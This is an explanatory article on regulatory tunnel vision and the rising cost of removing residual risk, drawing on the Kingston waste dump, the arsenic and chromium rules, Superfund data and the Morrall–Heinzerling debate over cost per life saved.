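# Regulatory tunnel vision and the diminishing returns of removing residual risk

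## What is regulatory tunnel vision?

Regulatory tunnel vision is the pursuit of one safety goal so far that the last increment of protection does little good, or even net harm. Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, named it in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), which grew out of his 1992 Holmes Lectures at Harvard. He argued that an agency responsible for one hazard takes the cheap and obvious measures first, then spends more and more on the residual risk that remains, while risks that are larger or cheaper to reduce go unattended elsewhere. Breyer was writing about American health, safety and environmental rules. People now make the same complaint, and the opposite one, about artificial intelligence, as companies and legislatures decide how much to spend on protection against harms that are hard to measure.

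### The New Hampshire waste dump

Breyer's best-known illustration came from a case in his own court. From the late 1950s to 1980, firms reconditioned steel drums and handled chemical waste on a site near Kingston, New Hampshire. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued them in 1980 to force a cleanup, and all but International Minerals & Chemical Corporation (IMC) eventually settled. IMC had already spent about $2.6 million digging up and treating its 5.88 acres, but EPA wanted the soil even cleaner, at an additional cost of $9.3 million. Breyer (1990) wrote the appeal ruling, *United States v. Ottati & Goss Inc*, and wondered in it whether the government had put its effort into getting from "quite clean" to "extremely clean" at three to four times the price.

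The story became more definite as people retold it. Zubler (1994), in a book note on *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, wrote that the extra $9.3 million "was spent" and that everyone agreed more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000. Williams, in a review of the same book, added that there were no children or even residences in the vicinity. But the court record shows that EPA was still asking for the $9.3 million, which nobody had yet spent, and that the evaporation estimate came from an expert witness for IMC. Breyer's court took no view of the argument that IMC built on that estimate.

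About 450 people lived within a mile of the site, according to EPA's *Superfund Program Implements the Recovery Act*. EPA's *Superfund Record of Decision* (1987) reports that homes in the area drew their drinking water from private wells, though EPA had traced no contamination in those wells to the dump. Residents had earlier complained of fish kills in the neighbouring pond and skin irritation among swimmers.

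Breyer's account holds up better on the narrower question of exposure to the soil itself. EPA wanted to cut the limit for PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals that can cause cancer, from 50 parts per million to 20. Its expert reached that figure by assuming that developers would build houses on the site and that small children would eat a little dirt from their yards on 245 days a year for three and a half years. Breyer calculated that each child would eat about six ounces in total. The expert's method allowed 70 parts per million if the children ate dirt on only 70 days a year. IMC's witnesses thought housing was unlikely, and the appeals court let the limit of 50 stand.

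EPA did better on volatile chemicals, such as benzene and cleaning solvents. It wanted a limit of one part per million, and the trial judge had settled for five to ten. But when a contractor dug 62 test pits after IMC's cleanup, more than half held soil above ten parts per million. Some readings ran to several hundred, and IMC's own contractor seems to have accepted 87 as a reasonable average. Breyer's court sent this issue back for a further cleanup. The dispute over these chemicals was hardly about a last small remainder, because IMC had missed even the laxer target. The trial ruling, *United States v. Ottati & Goss, Inc* (1988), gives another reason not to assume that anyone knew what remained, since the cleanup crew expected no more than 300 buried drums and found over 3,000.

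Later events partly support both sides. EPA's *Five-Year Review Report for Ottati & Goss/Kingston Steel Drum Superfund Site* records that a 1993 settlement paid for further government work. In 1999 EPA decided to restrict IMC's former land to commercial use, with no day care, so it no longer had to consider the hypothetical child in the yard. It also relaxed its PCB limit for sediment from one part per million to ten. Yet in 2001 and 2002 contractors dug up and treated 72,347 tons of soil there. At a typical density, that is around 50,000 cubic yards, compared with about 19,000 cubic yards of soil and sediment in the 1987 plan.

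### Three faults that need different evidence

Breyer described two other faults alongside tunnel vision. The first was "random agenda selection," in which publicity and politics determine, almost by accident, which hazards an agency takes up. The second was "inconsistency," in which agencies estimate and value risks by different methods and overlook how one rule affects another's goals. Breyer traced all three faults to a "vicious circle" of public fear, congressional reaction and scientific uncertainty, and proposed a central group of expert officials to correct them. The Cato Institute's *Better Bureaucrats?* points out that he nonetheless gave EPA high marks and thought only some of its rules went too far.

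Inconsistency between regulations is easily mistaken for tunnel vision. Zubler, for instance, compares a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins, at about $100,000 per life saved, with a hazardous waste rule at $4.2 billion. The gap is strong evidence of inconsistency, but it does not show that either agency pushed its last increment of risk reduction too far. The waste rule may have been poor value from the first dollar, and the cabin rule may not have gone far enough.

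Evidence of tunnel vision has to compare a stricter and a laxer version of the same measure. Christopher DeMuth, later a regulatory official under President Reagan, described the pattern in 1980 in just those terms: regulators demand the removal of 95 percent of a risk when 90 percent would cost half as much. The Kingston case has this form, with two limits for the same soil. Much of Breyer's other evidence does not. Williams lists his figures of roughly $250 million per life for removing asbestos from schools and $180 million for some workplace benzene rules. These are averages over a whole measure, and they cannot show at what point the money stopped doing much good. (Where a rule comes on top of earlier controls, though, its whole cost may be the cost of a last increment.)

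Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, complained that the wider debate was similarly imprecise. Reformers in Congress and the universities relied heavily on the claim that regulators had the wrong priorities, and he asked what precisely it meant. The meaning of "tunnel vision" has also shifted. Persad (2017), in *Beyond Administrative Tunnel Vision*, uses it for administrators who ignore effects outside their own sector, such as how a health decision affects schools. An agency could make that mistake without ever trying to remove a tiny risk.

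### Statistical lives and their price

All these figures count "statistical lives", since nobody can say whose cancer a cleaner field prevents. *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) gives an example. A rule that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people should prevent one death, which counts as one statistical life saved. If each person would pay $50 for that reduction, together they would pay $5 million, which is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Economists estimate the VSL from surveys or from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs. It applies only to small risks spread over many people, and doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

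American agencies use different figures for the VSL. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million, each person in the example above would pay $142. The Daily Beast (2026) put EPA's figure at roughly $11.7 million.

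In January 2026, EPA stopped using its VSL for two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. It no longer puts a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on these pollutants prevent, because it considered the estimates too uncertain, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that the agency would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News (2026). The Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* objects that an uncertain benefit calls for a range of estimates. This seems right, because a benefit without a dollar value counts as zero when costs and benefits are compared in dollars.

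A measure's cost per life saved is its net cost divided by the number of deaths it should prevent, and it can be compared with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Cost per life-year divides by the years of life gained instead. Suppose two programmes each cost $40 million and save ten people. If the first group would live another 40 years and the second another five, both programmes cost $4 million per life, but the first costs $100,000 per life-year and the second $800,000. The choice of unit can therefore determine which programme looks better, and it has caused political trouble. In 2003 EPA tried valuing older people's statistical lives 37 percent below younger people's in one analysis, but dropped the approach after critics called it the "senior death discount".

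Timing also affects a rule's cost per life saved. Many rules cost money now and prevent cancers decades later, and analysts discount those benefits by a fixed percentage a year. In its 2003 guidance, the White House told agencies to show results at both 3 and 7 percent. One life saved 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a life today at 3 percent and as 0.13 at 7 percent. A measure that spends $5 million today to save that life therefore costs about $12 million per discounted life at 3 percent, below the Department of Transportation's VSL, and $38 million at 7 percent, far above it.

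### Average and marginal cost

The most important distinction for understanding tunnel vision is between average and marginal cost. Suppose the basic version of a rule costs $10 million and saves ten lives, while a stricter version costs $50 million and saves eleven. The stricter version's average cost is about $4.5 million per life, which looks like good value. But its marginal cost, the extra cost of saving the eleventh life, is $40 million. An agency that reports only the average won't notice this.

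The evidence before the court in the Kingston case allows a rough estimate of the cost per cancer prevented. It put the cancer risk from a lifetime's exposure to soil with 7 parts per million of volatile chemicals at one in 100,000, and with 70 parts per million at one in 10,000. If 100 people spent their whole lives on IMC's 5.88 acres, which is a generous assumption, going from 7 parts per million to 1 would prevent about 0.0009 cancers, so the $9.3 million comes to nearly $11 billion per case. If the soil started at 87 parts per million, the average that IMC's contractor accepted, the same money would prevent about 0.012 cancers, at about $750 million each.

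This calculation leaves out the stricter PCB limit, which the $9.3 million would also have paid for, and any harm through well water, for which the trial court had ordered a separate cleanup. Even so, both results are so far above any VSL that Breyer's complaint probably holds despite the test pit findings. But the results differ fourteenfold because they assume different levels of remaining soil contamination, which the parties were disputing.

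### Dividing a fixed budget

Behind Breyer's diagnosis is a standard result in economics. With a fixed budget, spending saves the most lives when the last dollar spent on each hazard saves the same number. Write L₁(x₁) for the lives saved by spending x₁ on one hazard and L₂(x₂) for the lives saved by spending x₂ on another, and suppose that each further dollar saves fewer lives than the one before. The total is greatest when the two marginal returns are equal, L₁′(x₁) = L₂′(x₂). If they differ, moving a dollar from the lower return to the higher one saves more lives at no extra cost. (A hazard whose very first dollar does worse than this common return should get nothing.)

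Here are two hazards with invented figures.

| Successive $10 million | Lives saved, hazard A | Cost per extra life, A | Lives saved, hazard B | Cost per extra life, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | $1.25 million | 6 | $1.7 million |
| Second | 4 | $2.5 million | 4 | $2.5 million |
| Third | 1 | $10 million | 2 | $5 million |
| Fourth | 0.2 | $50 million | 1 | $10 million |

Suppose $40 million is available to reduce two hazards, A and B. An agency focused on A might spend $30 million on it and leave $10 million for B, which saves 19 lives in total. Moving $10 million from A to B would save one fewer life from A but four more from B, for a total of 22. No other split in steps of $10 million saves more. The agency would not notice the waste by looking at its average cost for A, which is a reasonable $2.3 million per life saved.

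The same table can also justify spending more. At a VSL of $14.2 million, every step in it is worth its cost except A's fourth. A government that applied that test would raise the budget from $40 million to $70 million and save 26 lives. The larger budget would include the agency's third step on hazard A, which was wasteful when money was short. So a high marginal cost for one hazard does not show that a country regulates too much overall, because it may be spending too little on other hazards.

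Money also can't always be moved between programmes as freely as it can in a table. The $9.3 million at Kingston would have come from IMC, and if the company had kept it, no clinic or road programme would have received any of it. The government did have a fixed supply of staff, however, and Breyer asked in his ruling whether its lawyers' time might have been spent on other cases.

Counting lives also leaves out values such as consent and fairness, which many people think matter here. The equal-returns rule treats every death alike, whether the victim is a driver who chose to speed or someone whose well lies downhill from another person's waste drums. A critical review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* argues that much of what Breyer saw as malfunction was policy that reflected other values. Fairness can favour the polluter too. The Kingston trial judge thought it unfair for EPA to tighten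 its standard after IMC had cleaned up to the existing one.

A ranking by deaths alone also leaves out nonfatal harm, which can be large, unless analysts add it separately. When the Federal Railroad Administration required automatic train controls in 2010, it valued the deaths avoided over 20 years at $175 million to $269 million, and the injuries avoided at $133 million to $204 million. Counting only deaths would have left out more than two-fifths of the rule's health benefit.

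## Why does removing the last of a risk cost so much?

Removing the last of a risk is expensive partly because people take the cheapest measures first. A chemical plant, for example, will fix its leaking valves before it rebuilds its reactors. But the cost per life saved would rise even if every measure cost the same, because each one has less risk left to reduce.

Suppose a pollutant kills 100 people a year, and a filter costing $90 million a year removes 90 percent of the pollutant that reaches it. The first filter saves 90 people a year, at $1 million each. A second, identical filter behind it saves nine, at $10 million each, and a third saves 0.9, at $100 million per life. In general, if R people would die without protection, and each stage removes a share r of the risk that reaches it, stage n saves R·r·(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ lives. If every stage costs the same, the cost per life grows by a factor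 of 1/(1 − r) with each stage, which is tenfold for a filter that removes 90 percent and twofold for one that removes half.

Real costs are lumpier than this. A town that has to build a treatment plant anyway may pay little extra for one that works slightly better, in which case the second step is cheaper than the first. To find out, an analyst calculates the marginal cost of the step from a laxer version of a rule to a stricter one, which agencies call the incremental cost:

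incremental cost per life = (C₂ − C₁) / (D₂ − D₁)

Here C₁ is the yearly cost of the laxer version and D₁ is the number of deaths it avoids each year. C₂ and D₂ are the same quantities for the stricter version. Both versions must be measured against the same baseline. Most published comparisons, including the much-quoted table that the White House economist John Morrall compiled in 1986, give only one figure for each rule, so they can't be used for this subtraction.

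### Arsenic in drinking water

High concentrations of arsenic in drinking water cause cancers of the bladder, lung and skin. The American limit of 50 micrograms per litre dated from 1975, before scientists classed arsenic as a carcinogen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) cut the limit to 10 and gave the extra costs and the extra fatal cancers avoided at limits of 20, 5 and 3.

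The table below uses EPA's figures for costs and deaths, with costs in 1999 dollars at a 3 percent discount rate. The last two columns are calculated by dividing those figures.

| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Extra cost per year | Extra deaths avoided per year | Cost per extra death avoided | Average cost per death avoided, from 50 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $66.8 million | 10.2–11.3 | $5.9–6.5 million | $5.9–6.5 million |
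| 10 | $113.6 million | 11.1–18.5 | $6.1–10.2 million | $6.1–8.5 million |
| 5 | $234.4 million | 7.8–23.9 | $9.8–30.1 million | $7.7–14.3 million |
| 3 | $283.0 million | 3.5–20.4 | $13.9–80.9 million | $9.4–21.4 million |

The ranges are wide because EPA had to extrapolate from people in rural Taiwan, who had drunk water with far more arsenic and had also taken in arsenic from food and cooking water. If the risk is at the low end, tightening the limit from 5 to 3 costs about $81 million per death avoided, compared with an average of $21 million for the whole cut from 50 to 3.

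On the high estimate of risk, however, a later step can save more people than an earlier one. Tightening the limit from 50 to 20 avoids 11.3 deaths a year, while tightening it from 5 to 3 avoids 20.4, probably because many more people drink water with a little arsenic than water with a lot. The cost per death avoided still rises, because each tighter limit requires more water systems to install treatment. The residual risk from arsenic may therefore be substantial in total, and expensive to remove mainly because it is spread thinly over many towns.

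Many of those towns are small. Morgan and Simon (2014), in *National primary drinking water regulation for arsenic*, report that 97 percent of the water systems EPA expected to need treatment served 10,000 people or fewer. EPA forecast that households on these small systems would pay $38 to $327 more a year, compared with 86 cents to $32 on larger ones. A household's risk doesn't depend on the size of its water company, so for the same cut in arsenic, saving a life in a village can cost many times what it costs in a city. A national average doesn't show this difference either.

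EPA valued a statistical life at $6.1 million. It also counted the non-fatal cancers that each step would avoid, which lowers the cost per death avoided by about half a million dollars. At those values, a limit of 20 roughly breaks even, 10 passes only if the risk lies near the top of EPA's range, and 5 and 3 fail across the whole range. EPA considered 3 technically feasible and proposed 5 in June 2000, but it chose 10 after revising its estimates. Congress had given it the power in 1996 to set a looser limit than the feasible one when the benefits would not justify the costs. The same law requires any later limit to protect health at least as well, so a limit that proved too strict would have been hard to relax.

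This is close to the opposite of tunnel vision, because EPA calculated and published the cost of removing the last increments of risk, then decided not to require their removal.

It is harder to say whether EPA stopped in the right place. The agency could not quantify several other cancers or possible damage to the heart, lungs and nerves. If counting these harms doubled the number of deaths avoided, the step from 10 to 5 would cost about $4.9 million per death avoided on the high estimate of risk, and would pass EPA's test. The agency's data can therefore support a stricter limit than the one it chose.

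Jason Burnett and Robert Hahn of the AEI-Brookings Joint Center for Regulatory Studies drew the opposite conclusion in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2001). They started from 28 lives saved a year at the limit of 10 and doubled this to allow for harms EPA had not quantified. They then divided by five, reasoning that the body can process about 80 percent of the arsenic it takes in at low doses, which left 11 lives. Since cancers take years to develop, they assumed a 20-year delay and discounted at 7 percent, which brought their best estimate to $65 million per life saved for the whole cut from 50 to 10. Other assumptions gave results from $6.4 million to $130 million.

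Without discounting, saving the same 11 lives would cost about $19 million each, so discounting accounts for most of the $65 million. Burnett and Hahn admitted they had no strong basis for several of their numbers, including the delay and the shape of the risk at low doses. But EPA also thought it had probably overestimated the risk of the cancers it did count. The two sides disagreed mainly about toxicology and discounting, and neither disputed that avoiding each further death costs more as the limit comes down.

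### Chromium in workplace air

Some regulators calculate incremental costs but are not allowed to act on them. In 2006 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, tightened its limit on hexavalent chromium, a form of chromium that causes lung cancer. OSHA (2006) calculated the incremental cost per cancer avoided for a series of possible limits, but wrote that it "cannot use this information in selecting" one, because the law on such hazards does not let it weigh costs against benefits. It chose a limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift (GAO, *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration*).

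OSHA also tested when the benefits of each limit would exceed its costs. If the risk was at the bottom of its range, none of the limits was worth the money. If the risk was at the top and the discount rate was 7 percent, limits of 5 and 10 were worth it as long as the cancers took less than 25 years to appear. The laxer limit of 20 was worth it only if they took less than 20 years. Between 20 and 25 years, then, only the stricter limits were justified, which can happen when costs rise in large steps.

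The rule also left a risk far larger than the traces Breyer complained about. *Hexavalent Chromium Standard Falls Short*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, cites OSHA's own estimate that 10 to 45 of every 1,000 workers exposed at the new limit throughout their careers would die of lung cancer as a result. The group wanted a limit of 0.25, which would bring the risk below one in 1,000, a benchmark the Supreme Court had suggested in 1980. It blamed industry pressure for the weaker limit.

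### Superfund and the 731 cancers

Breyer's complaint has better support from Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, which also covered the Kingston dump. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi collected data on the risks and costs at 150 sites where EPA had chosen a remedy in 1991 or 1992, and published their results in *Calculating Risks* (1999). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, cleanup was costing more than $100 million per cancer averted at 101 of the 145 sites with any cancers to avert. The cleanups as a whole look like reasonable value, at $2.2 billion to avert 731 cancers, or an average of $3 million per case.

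These figures limit how much good the expensive cleanups can have done. Even if the 101 sites that cost over $100 million per cancer averted had used the whole $2.2 billion, they would have averted fewer than 22 cancers, or 3 percent of the total, so the other 44 sites must account for at least 709. People often cite Hamilton and Viscusi's work for a starker division, in which 95 percent of the spending removed only 0.5 percent of the cancer risk. If this refers to the same $2.2 billion and 731 cancers, the first 5 percent of the money averted cancers at about $150,000 each, and the other 95 percent at about $570 million each.

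This evidence mostly compares sites, so it is stronger evidence of poor targeting than of any single cleanup going too far. At half the sites, the total expected harm was less than a tenth of one cancer. Hamilton and Viscusi partly blame how EPA measured risk. The agency considered the danger to an individual living on the site rather than the number of cancers expected in the surrounding population, although people lived on only 14 of the 150 sites. EPA took the same approach at Kingston when it considered a hypothetical child in the yard.

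Reviewing the book in *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Katherine Probst objected that Hamilton and Viscusi had compared the entire cost of cleanup with its effect on cancer alone. Mining sites are among the most expensive to clean, and their main danger is often damage to the nervous system from lead, so dividing the cost of such a site by the number of cancer cases gives a huge figure that means very little.

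Probst also defended the attention to individuals. A count of cases puts little weight on a family that lives beside a remote dump and drinks badly polluted water, because the family is small. On this view, whether to protect people from a high personal risk or to prevent as many illnesses as possible is a question of values, which no cost figure can settle. Hamilton and Viscusi would have saved money by leaving more waste in place and restricting the use of the land. Probst doubted that anyone would enforce such restrictions for decades, and pointed to Love Canal in New York State, where the building of houses on a former industrial site led to the creation of Superfund. (EPA had already moved some way towards Hamilton and Viscusi by 1995, when it began to base cleanups on the likely future use of the land.)

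Later evidence on what the neighbours gained is mixed. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti reported in 2011 that mothers who lived within two kilometres of a site before its cleanup had a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of bearing a child with a congenital anomaly, a harm that cancer counts omit. But house prices rose hardly more around the first 400 sites that EPA chose for cleanup than around 290 that narrowly missed selection. This suggests that local people valued the work at well below its average cost of $43 million per site, although prices can't reflect the removal of dangers that buyers didn't know about.

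The sites in Hamilton and Viscusi's sample were cheaper to clean up, averaging about $15 million each. If a cleanup averted almost no cancer, its other benefits would have to be worth most of that sum to justify it. This is plausible for some lead-polluted mining sites with families nearby, but much harder to believe for 101 sites out of 145.

### Do the forecast costs come true?

Nearly all of these figures are based on cost forecasts made before the work was done. Defenders of strict regulation often argue that such forecasts are far too high. Their favourite example is vinyl chloride, a gas that is used to make PVC plastic and causes a rare liver cancer. In 1974 OSHA cut the permitted level in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, from an advocacy group that collects failed predictions of this kind, quotes an industry warning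 that any limit below 50 would mean the "liquidation of a major industry".

OSHA's consultant estimated that compliance would cost around $1 billion. It actually cost $228 million to $278 million, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The main firms complied within 18 months. Much of what they did was foreseeable, such as stopping leaks and improving ventilation, but within a year of the rule one company was also selling a new "stripping" process that made the plastic more efficiently and reduced workers' exposure.

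The example shows a weakness in the filter calculation, where every stage uses the same technology and the cost per life saved can therefore only rise. A new production process can remove most of a hazard at once and lower the cost of every level of risk reduction, and a strict limit gives firms a reason to look for such a process.

OSHA expected its 1978 cotton dust limits to cost textile mills $280.3 million a year, but they cost $82.8 million. Foreign competition was already pushing the mills to replace old machinery, and the new machines happened to produce less dust. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the lower dust levels with reducing crippling lung disease from 20 percent of the workforce to about 1 percent.

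But innovation doesn't always arrive on time. OSHA's 1978 rule on airborne lead cut the limit from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, and gave the smelters that recycle lead five years to comply. The agency was counting on new smelting methods, but one of them reached only a single American plant, whose owner went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. By 1994 most of these smelters still exceeded even the old limit of 200, and their owners relied on respirators and better hygiene instead. Judged only by spending on new equipment, the rule might have seemed cheaper than expected, even though much of the intended reduction in airborne lead never happened.

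Larger samples show the same problem. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared cost forecasts with later estimates for 25 rules, most of them American. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated only two, and been about right on five. The evidence on the other six was inconclusive.

Cost per life saved depends on the cost of each unit of protection, and EPA and OSHA showed no consistent bias in estimating that cost. EPA overestimated the cost of removing a unit of pollution for three rules, underestimated it for four and was about right on four. OSHA overestimated unit costs for three rules, underestimated them for two and was about right on three. Total costs were often lower than estimated because firms complied less than expected or had less pollution to remove, and in those cases the benefits were lower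 too.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a regulator expects 100 plants to each cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. The cost per plant and the $20 million total both match the forecast, so someone who checked only the total would find no error. But the plants had been emitting only 50 units each, so the rule removes 2,500 units instead of 7,500, and each unit costs $8,000, three times the forecast.

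Forecasts generally overestimate total costs, but public cleanup programmes seem to be an exception. Harrington and colleagues think costs are more likely to exceed the forecast when a programme is also a public investment, as Superfund is. At Kingston, for example, contractors eventually treated far more soil than EPA had planned for in 1987. If the same happened at other sites, Hamilton and Viscusi's figure of $2.2 billion may even be too low.

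Morgan and Simon tried to find out what water systems paid to comply with the arsenic rule, but they had good data on only 50 demonstration projects. At 42 of the 49 they could compare, the plant cost less to build than EPA's methods predicted for at least one of three standard technologies. But in the four cases where they could compare running costs directly, EPA's predictions were 19 to 58 percent too low. Many towns adopted iron-based filter materials that were still experimental in 2001, and one Arizona utility spent $15,000 to blend its water with a cleaner supply. In Michigan, however, state officials said that disposing of arsenic-laden waste water had often doubled the cost of the original system. Morgan and Simon concluded that they could not tell whether EPA's national cost estimate had been too high or too low.

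A study like this can check only the cost of meeting the limit the agency chose. Once towns had built for 10 micrograms, nobody could observe what they would have spent to reach 20 or 5, so the incremental costs in the arsenic table are still forecasts and probably always will be.

Tradable pollution permits are a partial exception, because a permit's price shows roughly what it costs to remove one more ton. Before the American market in sulphur dioxide permits opened, industry forecasts ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits were selling for about $150 when Harrington and colleagues wrote, partly because the equipment that removes the gas from power station smoke worked better than expected and old boilers could burn more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought. Regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules in the sample that used permits or charges. It is therefore risky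 to reject a further cut as too expensive because of a forecast, at least where firms can choose how to make the cut.

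## How much does the cost of saving a life differ between rules?

In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), ranked 44 federal rules by their cost per life saved. The cheapest included a requirement that car steering columns collapse in a crash, at $100,000 per life. The most expensive was a proposed limit on workplace formaldehyde, at $72 billion. If differences of this size are real, the government could save many more lives for the same money, and Breyer's complaint about inconsistency is hard to answer. But much of the spread depends on how Morrall counted, which economists and lawyers disputed for decades.

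### Morrall's 44 rules

Agencies had issued many hundreds of health and safety rules by then, but few had usable estimates of both costs and lives saved. *A Review of the Record* covers every rule Morrall could find with reasonably complete figures: 26 final rules, ten proposals and eight that agencies had rejected. Most of the data came from the impact statements that presidents since Gerald Ford had required agencies to write.

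The sample therefore misses some measures that would probably be at the extremes. For example, Morrall lacked good figures for the 1960s requirement that cars have seat belts and for many bans on substances with tiny risks. One proposed ban, on the cosmetic colouring Orange No. 17, would have saved one life in 2,000 years.

He also adjusted the agencies' estimates. He subtracted savings such as avoided property damage from each rule's cost, and counted 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved. Where an agency had relied on the highest of several risk estimates, he chose an intermediate one or the one that seemed most reliable, and for 12 rules he used estimates from published studies instead. If an agency assumed that a safety rule would prevent every accident of its kind, he often cut the assumed effect to about half. He mostly accepted the agencies'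 cost estimates. He discounted both costs and lives at 10 percent a year.

These are his results, in 1984 dollars. The safety and cancer groups leave out the rejected rules.

| Group | Number of rules | Median cost per life saved | Mean cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 26 | $2 million | $23 million |
| Proposed | 10 | $10 million | $9.1 billion |
| Rejected | 8 | $289 million | $400 million |
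| Safety | 17 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Cancer | 19 | $37.6 million | $4.8 billion |

At the median costs, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules but only 27 through cancer rules. This surprised specialists, several of whom had urged OSHA to shift its attention from accidents to disease, arguing that workers and employers can see a dangerous machine for themselves. Morrall attributed most of the gap to the law. Congress had told the safety agencies to do what was "reasonable" or "practicable", but had written laws on cancer risks that called for nearly absolute protection. One exception to the pattern was EPA's 1979 limit on trihalomethanes, by-products of chlorinating drinking water, which cost only $300,000 per life and saved an estimated 322 lives a year.

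Morrall found 16 careful studies of the value of a statistical life. Their estimates ran from $400,000 to $9.7 million, with a mean of $3.3 million. About half of the final rules looked worth their cost at that mean. Agencies that used an explicit value were settling on $1 million to $2 million at the time, according to *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States. The median final rule was borderline by that lower standard. Ten final rules cost $19 million or more per life, more than any of these values would justify.

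He warned that his figures were averages over whole rules, because he lacked the data to calculate marginal costs. Such averages can be misleading. OSHA's proposal on grain dust, which can explode in storage silos, would have cost $2.8 million per life overall. But most of the lives saved would have been at large export terminals, while small country silos would have borne most of the cost. A rule that covered only the terminals would have cost much less per life, and extending it to the country silos would have cost much more for each additional life saved.

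### Heinzerling's attack

Critics of regulation used Morrall's table to argue that rules often cost more than they were worth and that agencies ignored cheaper ways to save lives and had priorities that made no sense. In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, compared the table to an urban legend. She argued that scholars had repeated its numbers for a decade without asking how Morrall had arrived at them.

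She pointed out that many of the most expensive rules had never taken effect. Agencies had often rejected them because the benefits did not justify the costs, so a supporter of cost-benefit analysis should count those rejections as successes. Thirteen rules on the list cost more than $100 million per life saved. By 1986, eight had already been rejected, four were only proposals, and one, a ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed, was final.

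But most of the proposals later became final rules. *Economic Foundations of the Current Regulatory Reform Efforts* (Viscusi 1996) gives a later version of the list, with updates from Morrall. Eight of the ten proposals had become final rules, one was still pending, and OSHA had rejected the other, a limit on the fumigant EDB at $15.6 billion per life saved. The final rules included the formaldehyde limit (1987), an EPA rule on the disposal of hazardous waste on land (1988) at $3.5 billion per life, and EPA's asbestos ban (1989) at $104 million. Heinzerling's objection therefore holds for nine of the 13, but not for the most expensive rule.

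The $72 billion figure for formaldehyde has a different weakness. Morrall expected the rule to prevent 0.01 deaths a year, or one per century, and dividing almost any cost by so small a number gives an enormous result. Synapse Energy's *A History of Opposition to Federal Regulation* notes that formaldehyde causes few deaths but many painful non-fatal illnesses. Morrall converted hospital stays into lives, so preventing illnesses that rarely put anyone in hospital would add little to the rule's estimated benefit. The figure may be a fair estimate of the rule's cost per death avoided, but it is a poor guide to whether the rule was worthwhile.

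Heinzerling also found that Morrall's costs per life were always higher than the agencies' own estimates implied, sometimes 1,000 times higher. Part of the difference came from his lower estimates of risk. He had a reasonable case for some of these. For ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, he replaced OSHA's extrapolation from an animal experiment with an EPA estimate based on human data. Heinzerling answered that whether to trust animal studies, or to plan for the highest plausible risk, depends on how cautious one wants to be when the science is uncertain. This is a good argument for setting cautious limits, but a weaker one for using cautious numbers to rank rules. If analysts use worst-case estimates for cancer and accident records for car crashes, cancer rules will look more cost-effective than they are.

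### Eleven lives or a third of one

Most of the remaining difference came from discounting. OSHA's 1978 rule on arsenic in workplace air is the clearest example. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Inorganic Arsenic* (1983) records that the rule cut the limit from 500 micrograms per cubic metre to 10, based on substantial human data. Exposed workers faced an annual risk of death of 1.8 in 1,000, the highest for any final rule in Morrall's table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*.

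Morrall estimated that the rule would save 11.7 lives a year. After he discounted them at 10 percent for every year until the deaths would have occurred, Heinzerling found, about 0.35 remained. The size of the reduction implies a delay of t years, where

11.7 / 1.1ᵗ = 0.35, so t = ln(11.7 / 0.35) / ln(1.1) ≈ 37 years.

The table gives a cost of $92.5 million per life. Multiplying that by 0.35 lives implies a net cost of about $32 million a year. These are the results at other discount rates, with the cost and the delay held fixed.

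| Discount rate | Lives counted per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 11.7 | $2.8 million |
| 3 percent | 3.9 | $8.2 million |
| 7 percent | 1.0 | $33 million |
| 10 percent | 0.35 | $92.5 million |

Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1984, so in today's money the rule costs about $9 million per life without discounting and about $25 million at 3 percent. The first figure is below the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, and the second is above it. Readers can't see this from Morrall's table because he printed the undiscounted 11.7 lives beside the discounted cost of $92.5 million per life. Multiplying the two gives a cost of $1.1 billion a year, which is more than 30 times too high.

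Once Heinzerling removed both adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life. Common estimates of the VSL were $3 million to $7 million when she wrote, so nearly every rule fell within or below that range. She added that these figures leave out illnesses that nobody could quantify, damage to ecosystems, and values such as fairness. Because both her numbers and Morrall's depended on value judgements, she did not claim that hers were true and his false.

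### Should lives be discounted at all?

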